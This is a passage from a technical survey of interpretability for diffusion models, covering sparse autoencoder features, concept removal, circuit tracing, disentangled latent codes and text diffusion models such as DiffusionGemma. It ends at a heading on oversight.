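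### Layout before the end of the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi followed features over time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training separate dictionaries for three blocks at the start, middle and end of a 50-step run.

Researchers have named features without relying on a language model by generating images and using existing vision models to outline and label every object. They gave a feature an object's label if the areas where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object's outline. This method uses far more images than a person could inspect, but it can only assign labels that the vision models know.

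The named features then served to predict the layout of a picture:

1. Find the strongest features at each grid position.
2. Convert their labels to a word embedding, a vector that represents meaning.
3. Compare it with the embedding of an object in the prompt, such as "palm trees".
4. Mark the positions where the two are similar enough.

This predicted the layout surprisingly well from activations during the first step, when the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg had used linear probes to locate the main object by step 5 of 15. Deterministic sampling fixes the finished image from the start, and the prompt names the objects, so the features are needed only to predict where each object will be.

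Tinaz and colleagues then edited the features during generation. To place apples in one quadrant, they added the vectors for "apple" there and subtracted them everywhere else, which controlled the layout only early in generation. Adding a style feature at every position midway through changed the style without altering the layout, and edits near the end affected only small textures. These stages match when the sampler normally settles layout, style and detail.

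### SAeUron and concept removal

The main practical use of these dictionaries so far is to stop a model from drawing certain things, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) does this with one SAE trained on the activations of one block, pooled over all denoising steps.

To find the features for a concept, SAeUron compares prompts that contain it with prompts that don't. It scores each feature by its share of the total activation on prompts with the concept minus its share on prompts without it, averaged over denoising steps. If a feature accounts for 3% of the activation on prompts about horses and 0.2% on other prompts, its score is 0.028. SAeUron then suppresses the highest-scoring features whenever the model generates an image.

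This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so one can switch the removal off or choose a different concept without retraining. But anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the SAE. The SAE also slows generation. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured a 73.3% increase in generation time on SDXL Turbo and warn that such edits can cause visual artefacts.

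Their own method uses the SAE to suppress a concept's features in one block, records the corrected outputs and trains the block to produce them directly. In one-step generation, its average success rate at removing concepts was 36 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Because the SAE is needed only during training, users can't bypass the change by leaving it out.

### The same concept at different steps and layers

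Over a run, a denoiser's input changes from pure noise to an almost finished picture. The denoiser may represent a horse with one direction at the first step and another at the last, and with different directions in different blocks. If each step has its own dictionary, as in the study by Tinaz and colleagues, feature 300 at one step has no connection with feature 300 at another.

Sharing one dictionary between steps gives a feature the same identity throughout the run. The SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on one-step images still explained much of the variance over a 20-step run of ordinary SDXL, and after the start, the active features changed little from one step to the next. But small changes can add up over a run, and a feature that is active at every step can't be used to tell when its content first appeared.

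Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, address the timing problem. Their training example is the whole series of activations at one grid position, recorded at six points of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first predict each activation from the one before it and keep only the error:

r_i = a_i − ( W_i·a_{i−1} + b_i )

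Suppose a concept appears at the third recorded point and then fades by 10% at each later point, so that its strength is 0, 0, 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.3. With W_i = 0.9, the errors are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. A dictionary trained on these errors can describe the concept as one event, while a dictionary trained on the activations has to reproduce it at four points.

Yeung and colleagues tested whether features record when something happens by switching the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then used a linear classifier to predict the point from the change in the sparse code. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, "changes" refers to the errors r_i.

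| Training data for the dictionary | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, changes | Switch located, all features | Switch located, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series, errors only | 0.47 | 0.31 | 45% | 40% |
| Whole series, raw activations | 0.58 | 0.18 | 31% | 33% |
| Errors, separate dictionary for each step | 0.44 | 0.33 | 63% | 42% |
| Raw activations, one dictionary for all steps | 0.53 | 0.20 | 35% | 32% |

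The dictionary that reconstructed the activations best was the worst at locating the switch when all its features were used. Separate dictionaries located the switch best because each of their features belongs to a single step, but they can't follow a feature through the run. The new method can locate the switch and follow features through the run, with some loss of accuracy.

The size of one reported advantage depends on the measure. With a measure based on the same linear predictions used in training, 64% of features in the new dictionary had at least three-fifths of their effect at a single transition between recorded points, against 4% for raw series. With simple differences between steps, the figures were 59% and 37%.

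Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model and trained each version once. They acknowledge that their method shows when and where a feature changes, but not what the feature means or what causal role it plays.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) try to use one dictionary across layers as well as steps. Its 10,240 features are shared by four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0. A small adapter for each block converts that block's activations to a common form, and another component adjusts for the step number.

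The shared dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for four separate dictionaries of the kind that Surkov and colleagues trained. The separate dictionaries ran in their original one-step setting, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the shared dictionary was less stable. When Lei and Yao used new random seeds to find the ten features for a concept, about seven stayed the same, compared with eight or nine for the separate dictionaries.

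A shared feature dictionary makes it possible to track a concept through the network. As generation proceeded, activity for most concepts shifted from a block in the downsampling half of the U-Net towards the bottleneck and a later block. In the downsampling block, the average overlap between a concept's five strongest features and those at the start fell from 0.75 to 0.49. So even with a shared dictionary, most concepts have no single feature that represents them throughout generation.

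Lei and Yao used SAeUron's score to remove concepts. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector flagged 59 images from the original model and one after the edit, and that image showed only a bare foot. With the best earlier method in their comparison, the detector flagged 16.

For nudity, the edit subtracts up to five times a feature's own contribution, subject to a limit on the total change, so it can push the activations strongly in the opposite direction rather than only switching the feature off. The examples also show side effects. One feature was active for cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it can affect all three. Removing a horse sometimes produced a person with the horse's outline, and removing a green truck turned the background in its place green.

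### Tracing how features affect one another

A dictionary lists the features in a layer but does not show how earlier features produce later ones. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced these connections in FLUX.1 Schnell using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore replaces the layer's computation with a sum over sparse features, whereas an SAE describes only the result.

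FLUX.1 begins with 19 blocks that keep image positions and prompt words in separate streams, connected by attention. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16. To explain one feature in one image, they hold the attention pattern and the scaling of activations at the values for that image. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so the feature's value before its final threshold is an exact sum:

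p = constant + Σ z_i·w_i + inputs + errors

Here z_i is the strength of an earlier feature and w_i is the weight of its connection. The error terms contain whatever the transcoders do not reproduce. Repeating the calculation for the most important earlier features gives a graph of influences, called a circuit. A large graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on one high-end GPU.

In 20 examples, the share of influence from the text stream fell from 90% at the first of four steps to 5% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never did.

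The graphs also showed that some features inhibit others. On prompts about dogs, one text feature had negative connections to cat features. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both produced a cat 36% of the time. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which edit had produced them.

FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even if the prompt asks for a white one. In a more demanding test, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, and varied how they chose those three. The table shows the percentage of images with each outcome for eight prompts and 30 random seeds.

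| Choice of three additional features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the red feature suppressed | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph did better on colour than features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its main benefit was destroying fewer objects. It still failed on every image of a blue strawberry, probably because strawberries are recognised partly by their redness.

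All these edits multiplied the features' values by −80, pushing them far outside the range the network normally produces. An effect at that strength shows that a feature can influence the picture, but shows little about how much it normally does.

The graphs are also incomplete. In a typical simplified graph for an image feature, other features accounted for 46% of the value, error terms for 30% and inputs for 12%, and simplification removed the rest. For text features, other features accounted for 84%. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their case studies. They kept graphs that suggested a testable idea, whether or not the test later succeeded, which reduces the risk of reporting only successes.

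### Pictures made to activate a feature

Another way to interpret a feature is to create the image that activates it most. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies this technique, called feature visualisation, to the SAE from SAeUron. The method starts with a clean latent image and adjusts it 100 times in the direction that increases the feature's activation. Penalties keep the values within the range the autoencoder's decoder can handle.

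Some results were easy to recognise, including human figures, roses and cables. The same procedure applied to single channels of the layer, without the SAE, gave mixtures such as fur, eyes and paws. The comparison favours the SAE, but the two raw channels and the SAE features in the paper are selected case studies, and no one rated a random sample.

Feature 9984 shows both the appeal and the weakness of the method. The images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, but the optimised pictures consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the feature detects diagonal composition. However, they write in one place that its top images clearly share this diagonal and in another that the images have no legible shared concept. People may see the diagonal only if they already know to look for it.

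Other evidence for this interpretation is weak. Adding the feature during generation produced no diagonals. Its activation reached only 3 to 4 on ordinary images but up to 10.6 on the optimised pictures, which may therefore show an extreme that never occurs in practice. The optimisation also failed without a suitable starting image, which the researchers made by adding the same feature during generation. Measuring the feature on new images with and without diagonal layouts would be a simple test of the name.

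### Answering questions about activations

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) describes a system that interprets activations without a feature dictionary. It takes activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answers written questions about the image being generated. A small network condenses the activations into 64 vectors and inserts them into the language model Llama 3.1 8B in place of words. The system was trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers about finished images.

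Some questions are about details stated in the prompt, and others are about details the prompt leaves open. For example, if the prompt is just "capital letter a", the system might have to say that the letter will be dark green. Questions about unstated details are a better test, because the system could answer the others using only the prompt information contained in the activations.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the system at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. It answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the predicted clean image from the same step, and its advantage was largest early on. Accuracy was much lower when the system received no activations or activations from a different image, so it wasn't just guessing likely answers from the questions. Answers about layout and lighting were already fairly accurate at step 6, but answers about texture, clothing and colour improved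 more over time.

Training partly explains the result of the comparison, since the new system was trained on activations from unfinished images and the vision-language model was a general-purpose one. Like any powerful probe, the system may also do part of the computation itself. Its training questions were about the finished image, so its answers are predictions of that image, not descriptions of what the denoiser is computing.

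Two further experiments tested whether the system had found information that the denoiser uses. In the first, the researchers trained small changes to the denoiser's weights until the system gave a desired answer, such as that the picture was a pencil drawing. When they allowed only a small overall change to the picture, the attribute appeared in 41% of images, compared with 16% when the vision-language model replaced the system and 17% with Concept Sliders, an established editing method. When they allowed a larger change, the attribute appeared in 81% of images with the system and 76% with Concept Sliders.

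In the second experiment, they used the system's answers to rank 1,375 components of the denoiser by their effect on an attribute. They then replaced the outputs of the top components with those from another image, for example a watercolour instead of an oil painting. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 33% when the vision-language model ranked the components and 8% when they were chosen at random.

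These tests give better evidence of a causal role than accurate answers alone. However, an AI model judged whether each edit had succeeded, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones. They also trained the system on only one image model, with a single random seed.

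## Diffusion models trained to have a structured latent code

According to Luo, diffusion latents lack structure mainly because no encoder is trained to produce them. If so, adding a trained encoder to a diffusion model should produce a structured code. Preechakul and colleagues tested this most directly, by comparing an ordinary DDIM with what they call a diffusion autoencoder, a nearly identical model that also receives a code from a trained encoder.

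### The diffusion autoencoder

The encoder is a convolutional network that turns a clean image into 512 numbers, the semantic code z. The code has no grid, so each number can describe the whole picture. The denoiser receives z together with x_t and t, and z rescales the denoiser's channels throughout the U-Net. Both networks train together on the usual denoising loss:

‖ ε̂(x_t, t, z) − ε ‖², where z = Enc(x_0)

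This loss has no KL penalty and no separate reconstruction term. The encoder learns because a good code makes the noise easier to predict. For Gaussian data, a code that contains a component of variance λ exactly lowers the expected error by

SNR·λ / (1 + SNR·λ)

In the two-pixel example, an ordinary autoencoder trained on squared pixel error would gain nine times as much from storing the shared brightness (variance 1.8) as from storing the difference between the pixels (variance 0.2). With a denoising loss at an SNR of 10, storing the brightness lowers the loss by 0.95 and storing the difference lowers it by 0.67, a ratio of only about 1.4. Features that affect few pixels, such as whether the eyes are open, are therefore more likely to be stored in the code.

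The 512 numbers in z cannot hold every detail of an image, so the rest goes into a noise code x_T, which is computed by running the deterministic sampler backwards with z as an extra input. For example, if z held the brightness of a two-pixel picture, x_T would only have to determine the contrast.

Without a KL penalty, the semantic codes follow no known distribution, so new ones can't be sampled directly. Preechakul and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller diffusion model on the codes of the training images. To generate an image, they sample z from this model and x_T from a Gaussian, then decode the pair. With 100 steps, this gave an FID of 10.6 on faces, compared with 12.0 for the ordinary DDIM, but did slightly worse on horses, with 6.7 compared with 6.0.

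### What the two codes contain

When Preechakul and colleagues kept a face's semantic code fixed and sampled new noise codes, only small details changed, such as the pattern of the hair. Changing the semantic code gave a different person with a different face shape and lighting.

They also measured how well each code reconstructs an image, training the models on one collection of faces and testing them on 30,000 pictures from another. In the table, StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of generator that people often use to edit faces, and NVAE is a hierarchical VAE.

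| Model and code | Numbers in the code | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, noise code | 49,152 | 0.917 | 0.063 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, semantic code with random noise | 512 | 0.677 | 0.073 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, both codes | 49,664 | 0.991 | 0.011 |
| StyleGAN2 | 512 | 0.677 | 0.168 |
| NVAE | 6,005,760 | 0.984 | 0.001 |

The 512-number semantic code reconstructed images almost as well as the DDIM's full noise code when measured by LPIPS, which approximates perceived difference, but much worse when measured by SSIM, which depends on exact local structure. The semantic code therefore contains most of what a viewer would notice, while the exact pixel detail is in the noise.

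The diffusion autoencoder also blended faces more smoothly than the DDIM. When Preechakul and colleagues blended two portraits, interpolating the semantic codes linearly and the noise codes spherically, the head pose, background and facial features changed gradually. The DDIM's blends resembled neither person. The researchers measured smoothness by how much the decoded image changes perceptually for a tiny step along the path, and the diffusion autoencoder did significantly better on 200 pairs of faces.

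Linear classifiers predicted 40 facial attributes from the semantic code with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.891 for StyleGAN2's code. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5.) AUROC was nearly perfect for eyeglasses and smiling but only 0.73 for big lips and 0.74 for a pointy nose.

Moving the code along a classifier's weights changed the attribute that the classifier detects in real photographs. The edited faces were more similar to the originals than StyleGAN2's edits were, as measured by a face-recognition network (for example, 0.89 against 0.70 when changing age). StyleGAN2 was at a disadvantage because its code reconstructed the original faces poorly even before editing.

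These tests do not include a linear classifier on the ordinary DDIM's noise code. Haas and colleagues found a usable smile direction in such a code using more than 200 labelled examples, so the difference may be one of degree.

The noisy states still follow the noising formula and are no more structured than before. The noise code now determines less of the image, and its role is easiest to see with unusual inputs. When Preechakul and colleagues gave a picture of a horse to a model trained on faces, the two codes together still reconstructed it well, but the noise code was visibly non-Gaussian and contained details of the horse. They warn that codes for such images may no longer be suitable for interpretation or blending.

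The experiment supports Luo's diagnosis but doesn't show which part of it matters, because the new code is both trained and compact. Shrinking the code from 512 to 64 numbers made reconstruction worse, but the experiment did not include a trained code as large as the image.

### Directions without axes

A classifier may combine all 512 numbers, so high accuracy does not mean that any one of them tracks smiling. The total AUROC difference (TAD) tests single coordinates. For each attribute, it measures the gap between the coordinate that predicts it best and the second best, then adds up the gaps. *Disentangled representations via score-based variational autoencoders* (Lyo, Simoncelli and Savin, 2025) reports that the diffusion autoencoder scored only 0.155 on celebrity faces, with coordinates that captured two attributes, while a β-VAE scored 0.088.

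The low score follows from the design. The semantic code enters the denoiser through learned linear maps, so rotating every code and applying the opposite rotation in those maps leaves the denoiser's predictions and the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour any particular axes, whereas a VAE's diagonal covariance does. Adding an encoder gave the model readable directions, but an encoder alone isn't enough for disentanglement.

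### Mixing the codes of two pictures

DisDiff, which Tao Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a loss that reduces the mutual information between parts of the code. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, use the same encoder and decoder designs as DisDiff but replace its loss with a test of whether parts of different codes fit together:

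1. Encode two images into the same number of parts.
2. Build a mixed code by taking each part from one image or the other at random.
3. Decode the mixed code into a picture.
4. Use a separate, frozen diffusion model to push the encoder towards mixed codes that decode to realistic pictures.
5. Encode the new picture and penalise any mismatch with the mixed code.

Step 5 is necessary because the decoder could otherwise ignore the mixed code and draw any realistic picture. Jung and colleagues report what each loss contributes on the Shapes3D scenes:

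| Losses in training | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 0.492 | 0.175 |
| Denoising and realism | 0.597 | 0.224 |
| Denoising and matching codes | 0.769 | 0.597 |
| All three | 1.000 | 0.887 |

The first row is the best evidence on whether an encoder alone is enough. An encoder with a diffusion decoder and no further loss scored far below FactorVAE, an ordinary VAE method whose DCI on the same data is 0.611. The last row probably comes from a favourable run, since the averages over ten runs were 0.975 and 0.837.

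The mixing rule has to suit the data. A scene has one floor colour, so the part for floor colour must come from only one of the two pictures. But a scene can contain any two objects, so Jung and colleagues let object parts swap places freely. Using the object rule on Shapes3D reduced DCI to 0.127.

When one part of the latent code was reserved for style and the others for objects, the method correctly transferred artistic style between pictures in 96.5% of cases. The best competing method succeeded in 12.2%, but none of the competing methods had a part reserved for style. The structure in the code partly reflects what the designers specified in advance.

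The impossibility theorem, which Jung and colleagues cite as the reason such preferences are needed, still applies when the method mixes codes from different pictures. Suppose pose and lighting can each take any value from −1 to 1, and a code stores their rotated mixtures, u = (pose + lighting)/√2 and v = (pose − lighting)/√2. Taking u from a picture with values (1, 1) and v from one with (1, −1) gives a pose of 2, which is impossible, so the realism loss would penalize this code. But the theorem shows that there are other mixtures that are independent of each other and have the same distribution as the original factors. Any combination of their values decodes to a realistic picture, and encoding that picture gives the same values back. If the method avoids these mixtures, it must be because they are harder for the networks to learn.

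### Separate tokens and flow matching

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching instead of denoising. The encoder outputs 20 numbers, and a small network expands each one into a vector called a token. The main network predicts the velocity V, which moves a noisy state towards the data. It uses cross-attention, which lets each position in the picture take more information from some tokens than others. The whole process runs on the compressed codes of a frozen, pretrained autoencoder.

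To separate the tokens, the method divides the velocity V among them. At each position, token i receives a share a_i, and the shares add up to 1. An extra loss penalises the squared cosine similarity between a_i·V and a_j·V for every pair of tokens.

Each piece is the same velocity multiplied by non-negative shares, so two pieces can be perpendicular only if they never overlap where the velocity is non-zero. The loss encourages tokens to control different regions, which makes sense for a wall and a floor. It is less clear why the loss would separate an object's colour from its shape, because both affect the same region.

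The scores without this loss suggest that much of the separation has another source. Chi and colleagues tested variants of the model on Shapes3D and on MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered images of a robotic arm with seven factors:

| Variant | Shapes3D, DCI | MPI3D-toy, FactorVAE score | MPI3D-toy, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |
| Without the separation loss | 0.946 | 0.804 | 0.637 |
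| Channel scaling instead of cross-attention | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.440 |
| 5 tokens instead of 20 | 0.710 | 0.443 | 0.282 |

Replacing cross-attention with channel scaling, which the diffusion autoencoder uses, did more damage than removing the loss. One likely reason is that, with cross-attention, each number in the code passes through its own non-linear network, so the model cannot cancel a rotation of the code with a single matrix. Five tokens are too few for each of the seven factors to have its own.

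Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 30 on MPI3D-toy raised DCI disentanglement from 0.649 to 0.757 but lowered completeness from 0.609 to 0.573. Each token may still encode one factor, with several tokens encoding the same one. Chi and colleagues list the choice of the number of tokens as a limitation.

### How fair the comparison with VAEs is

The next table compares these methods with two VAE methods. DAVA is the strongest VAE in Chi and colleagues' comparison on MPI3D-toy. EncDiff also relies on cross-attention, and DyGA pulls parts of the code towards a set of Gaussian clusters.

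| Method | Type | Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | Shapes3D, DCI | MPI3D-toy, FactorVAE score | MPI3D-toy, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | VAE | 0.840 | 0.611 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| DAVA | VAE | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| DisDiff | Diffusion | 0.902 | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| Jung and colleagues | Diffusion | 0.975 | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.458 |
| EncDiff | Diffusion | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.685 |
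| DyGA | Diffusion | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| Chi and colleagues | Flow matching | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |

(Jung and colleagues call their third data set simply MPI3D.)

The large gap between the VAEs and the newest methods cannot be attributed solely to replacing a VAE's decoder with a diffusion model, because the newer methods also change the encoder, the shape of the code and the losses. Chi and colleagues' model, like several of its diffusion competitors, starts from the output of a pretrained autoencoder. Chi and colleagues also apply PCA to codes with many dimensions before calculating the scores, which a VAE with ten coordinates does not need.

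The VAE results look weak. A random guess among seven factors is right 14.3% of the time, so FactorVAE's score of 0.152 on MPI3D-toy is barely above chance. Chi and colleagues say they used official implementations where available, but their average scores for FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DisDiff match Jung and colleagues' to three decimal places, which suggests both teams took them from earlier work. A VAE tuned for this data set with a similar budget might do better.

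Comparisons between diffusion models are more informative. Jung and colleagues use the same encoder and decoder designs as DisDiff, so their higher scores on Shapes3D and MPI3D probably come from the training losses. The leading methods have similar scores. Chi and colleagues beat DyGA's FactorVAE score on MPI3D-toy by 0.001, and their lead over EncDiff in DCI is smaller than the standard deviation across EncDiff's runs.

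The newer methods seem to depend less on the random seed, which accounted for a large part of the variation in scores in the study of 12,000 VAEs. On Shapes3D, the standard deviation of DCI between runs was 0.032 for Chi and colleagues' method and 0.101 for FactorVAE.

On celebrity faces, Chi and colleagues report a TAD of 0.913, compared with 0.905 for DyGA and 0.638 for EncDiff. Real photographs have no complete list of true factors, so this score covers only the attributes that people labelled.

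### An encoder for a finished diffusion model

The methods so far train the diffusion model to use the code. Batzolis, Stanczuk and Schönlieb (2023), in *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder*, showed that a diffusion model trained without any code can serve as the decoder. They use Bayes' rule, which in terms of scores reads

∇ log p(x_t | z) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(z | x_t)

The existing denoiser provides the first term on the right. The second comes from an encoder trained to take a noisy image and its noise level and return a Gaussian distribution over codes. The gradient of this distribution's log density with respect to the image shows how to change the image to make the code z more probable. Adding the two terms steers generation towards images that match z.

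This design keeps the VAE's KL penalty, which caused problems for a decoder trained jointly with the encoder. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, Batzolis and colleagues measured these reconstruction errors:

| Model | KL weight β | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.01 | 0.269 |
| Encoder and diffusion decoder trained together | 0 | 0.127 |
| Encoder and diffusion decoder trained together | 0.01 | 0.562 |
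| Encoder trained for a frozen diffusion model | 0.01 | 0.125 |

Even a small penalty made the jointly trained model fail. A diffusion decoder can produce realistic images without using the code, so the encoder can reduce the penalty by putting less information in the code. Batzolis and colleagues attribute their own method's success to training one network at a time.

They measured only reconstruction, so their results do not show whether the code is disentangled. But the experiment separates the added code from the noisy states especially clearly, because the diffusion model's weights never changed. The new representation came entirely from the encoder, and without z the model would still assign a photograph the same noise code as before.

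### SAMI

Lyo and colleagues use the same rule for scores in SAMI (Score-based Autoencoder for Multiscale Inference) and examine what the code means. SAMI is trained to minimise a denoising loss plus a weighted KL penalty, and its encoder has a diagonal covariance like an ordinary VAE's. Increasing the penalty's weight separated the factors better until the code suddenly became uninformative, so Lyo and colleagues searched for a weight just below that point.

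They first trained SAMI on pictures of a disc that varied in horizontal position, vertical position and background brightness. When the code had three numbers, the two positions formed a roughly square grid. Position and brightness together formed a pattern more like polar coordinates, with the positions moving closer together as the background approached the disc's brightness. At the centre, where the two match, the disc is invisible and there is no position to encode. This is a sensible way to encode what is visible in the picture, but it does not give each factor its own straight axis.

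On celebrity faces, SAMI had a TAD of 0.583, much higher than the diffusion autoencoder's 0.155, although its coordinates captured only three attributes. Lyo and colleagues also chose promising axes without labels by looking for coordinates that the encoder determined precisely for a clean image. Changing two of these altered the smile and the lighting. Coordinates whose uncertainty grew quickly with added noise tended to control smaller features, such as eye movements.

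Most axes had a consistent meaning only near the starting picture, so the same change to a coordinate could have a different effect on another face. Lyo and colleagues derived a measure to find axes with a consistent meaning everywhere. The highest-ranked axes encoded pixel noise, but most of the others they identified were interpretable, including one for overall lighting.

The SAMI paper proves that disentanglement emerges under certain assumptions, chiefly that different features have different spatial scales. Noise then hides the features one after another, so training can separate them. When this assumption fits poorly, SAMI loses its advantage. On dSprites, where most of the variation falls within a narrow range of scales, its DCI disentanglement was 0.117, close to the VAE average.

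### A diffusion model as the encoder

*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) uses a diffusion model as the encoder, to produce the latent code. An ordinary VAE's encoder returns a single Gaussian for each input, which may be too simple. If the data arise as x = z² plus a little noise, an observation of 4 could come from a code near 2 or near −2, but a Gaussian has only one peak. In the paper's example, the decoder adapted to this limitation by learning a mostly linear function instead of the square.

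A diffusion model can represent both peaks, but passing reconstruction errors back through its many sampling steps takes a lot of computation. Premkumar and Lucioni therefore alternate between two updates. First, they use a short random search, guided by the current decoder's gradients, to draw codes that suit that decoder, and they train the diffusion model to produce such codes. Then they train the decoder to reconstruct the input from its code. They present the method as a proof of concept that trains stably and gives coherent reconstructions.

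A more flexible encoder could make the code harder to interpret, because it lacks the diagonal covariance that gives a VAE its preferred axes.

### Changing the noisy states themselves

All these designs add a latent code but leave the noisy states unchanged. Giving those states more structure requires changing the noising process or how the denoiser responds to it.

An isometry penalty, an example of the second approach, trains the denoiser so that steps of equal length in the noisy state cause changes of nearly equal length in h-space. This should make the strength of an edit more predictable. But a rotation preserves every length, so the penalty cannot make a particular axis correspond to age or pose.

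Some diffusion models learn the noising process instead of using a fixed rule. They may learn how to transform the image before adding noise, for example, or how much noise to add to each pixel. Such a model has a trained encoder in Luo's sense, but its states are still as large as the image. If training only improves the likelihood, nothing requires the learned process to separate meaningful factors.

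Grouped latents change the order in which information disappears. The designer splits the data into groups and adds noise to one group at a time. In the two-pixel example, we could first turn the second pixel into noise while keeping the first one clean, then do the same to the first pixel. Deterministic sampling would give the code

(x₁, 1.67x₂ − 1.33x₁)

The first number is now exactly the first pixel, and the second is the part of the second pixel that the first does not predict. With ordinary noising, both numbers were mixtures of the two pixels. Reversing the order of the groups would swap the two pixels' roles.

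Similarly, if the designer split a photograph into a coarse version and the remaining detail, one part of the noise would control the layout and another would control the texture. People could then understand the structure of the noise code, but that structure would come from the designer's choice of groups, not from anything the model learned.

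## Text diffusion models and their intermediate drafts

Grouped latents change the order in which Gaussian noise reaches the data. Text diffusion models instead use noise made of the same symbols as the data, so their intermediate states are drafts in words. These models are a good test of whether readable states make a diffusion model interpretable.

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right, and never change it afterwards. A text diffusion model starts with a block of meaningless tokens and revises all positions in parallel over several steps.

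### Noise made of words

Some early text diffusion models added Gaussian noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), this worked poorly because the embeddings of real tokens fill a tiny part of the space, so generation often drifted into the empty regions between them. Rounding to the nearest token then produced unrelated words.

Newer models corrupt the tokens themselves. In masked diffusion, a special mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts what is missing. In uniform diffusion, random tokens from the vocabulary replace them. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the probability that a position holds token v at time t is

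κ_t · [v is the original token] + (1 − κ_t)/V

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and κ_t falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases. At κ_t = 0.1, a 256-token text keeps about 26 of its original tokens.

Gaussian noise alters every pixel of an image, whereas token noise leaves some words intact and completely replaces others. A reader can see which words are intact if the others are masked, but has to judge from context if they are replaced with random tokens. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, the advantage of random replacement (uniform diffusion) is that the model can still correct a token after filling it in, whereas masked diffusion locks it in.

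Token noise also removes information in a different order from Gaussian noise, which hides weak variation first. Token noise is equally likely to corrupt any position, so information that many words share lasts longest. If 20 words each reveal that a text is about football, at least one survives at κ_t = 0.1 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 10% for a name that occurs once.

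Generation partly follows this order. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked sparse autoencoder features in four text diffusion models. In MDLM, a small masked model, topic features completed half of their change within the first 2% of generation, while sentiment features took 23%. But in Dream-7B, which was adapted from an autoregressive model, topic, sentiment and style all emerged in the last quarter. The type of noise alone therefore does not determine the order.

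At each step, a text denoiser assigns a probability to every token at every position. These probabilities are more informative than a predicted clean image, which shows only an average, but they don't show which tokens belong together. If a text should contain either "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, sampling the two positions independently gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Later steps have to repair such mismatches.

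### What DiffusionGemma passes between steps

In June 2026, Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, a uniform diffusion model made by retraining the autoregressive model Gemma 4 26B A4B. It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. It can use up to 48 steps per canvas but usually stops after about 12. Each finished canvas becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

A separate team at Google DeepMind studied how well people can follow the model's reasoning. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe two things that pass from one step to the next:

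- The canvas holds one token per position. The sampler draws a candidate for each position, keeps the candidates where the model is nearly certain, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.
- The self-conditioning vectors, also one per position, carry the model's uncertainty. Each is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities.

For example, if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog". This vector can carry both possibilities to the next step, but a person can't read it directly, and the canvas shows at most one of the two words.

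### Why unread steps matter for oversight

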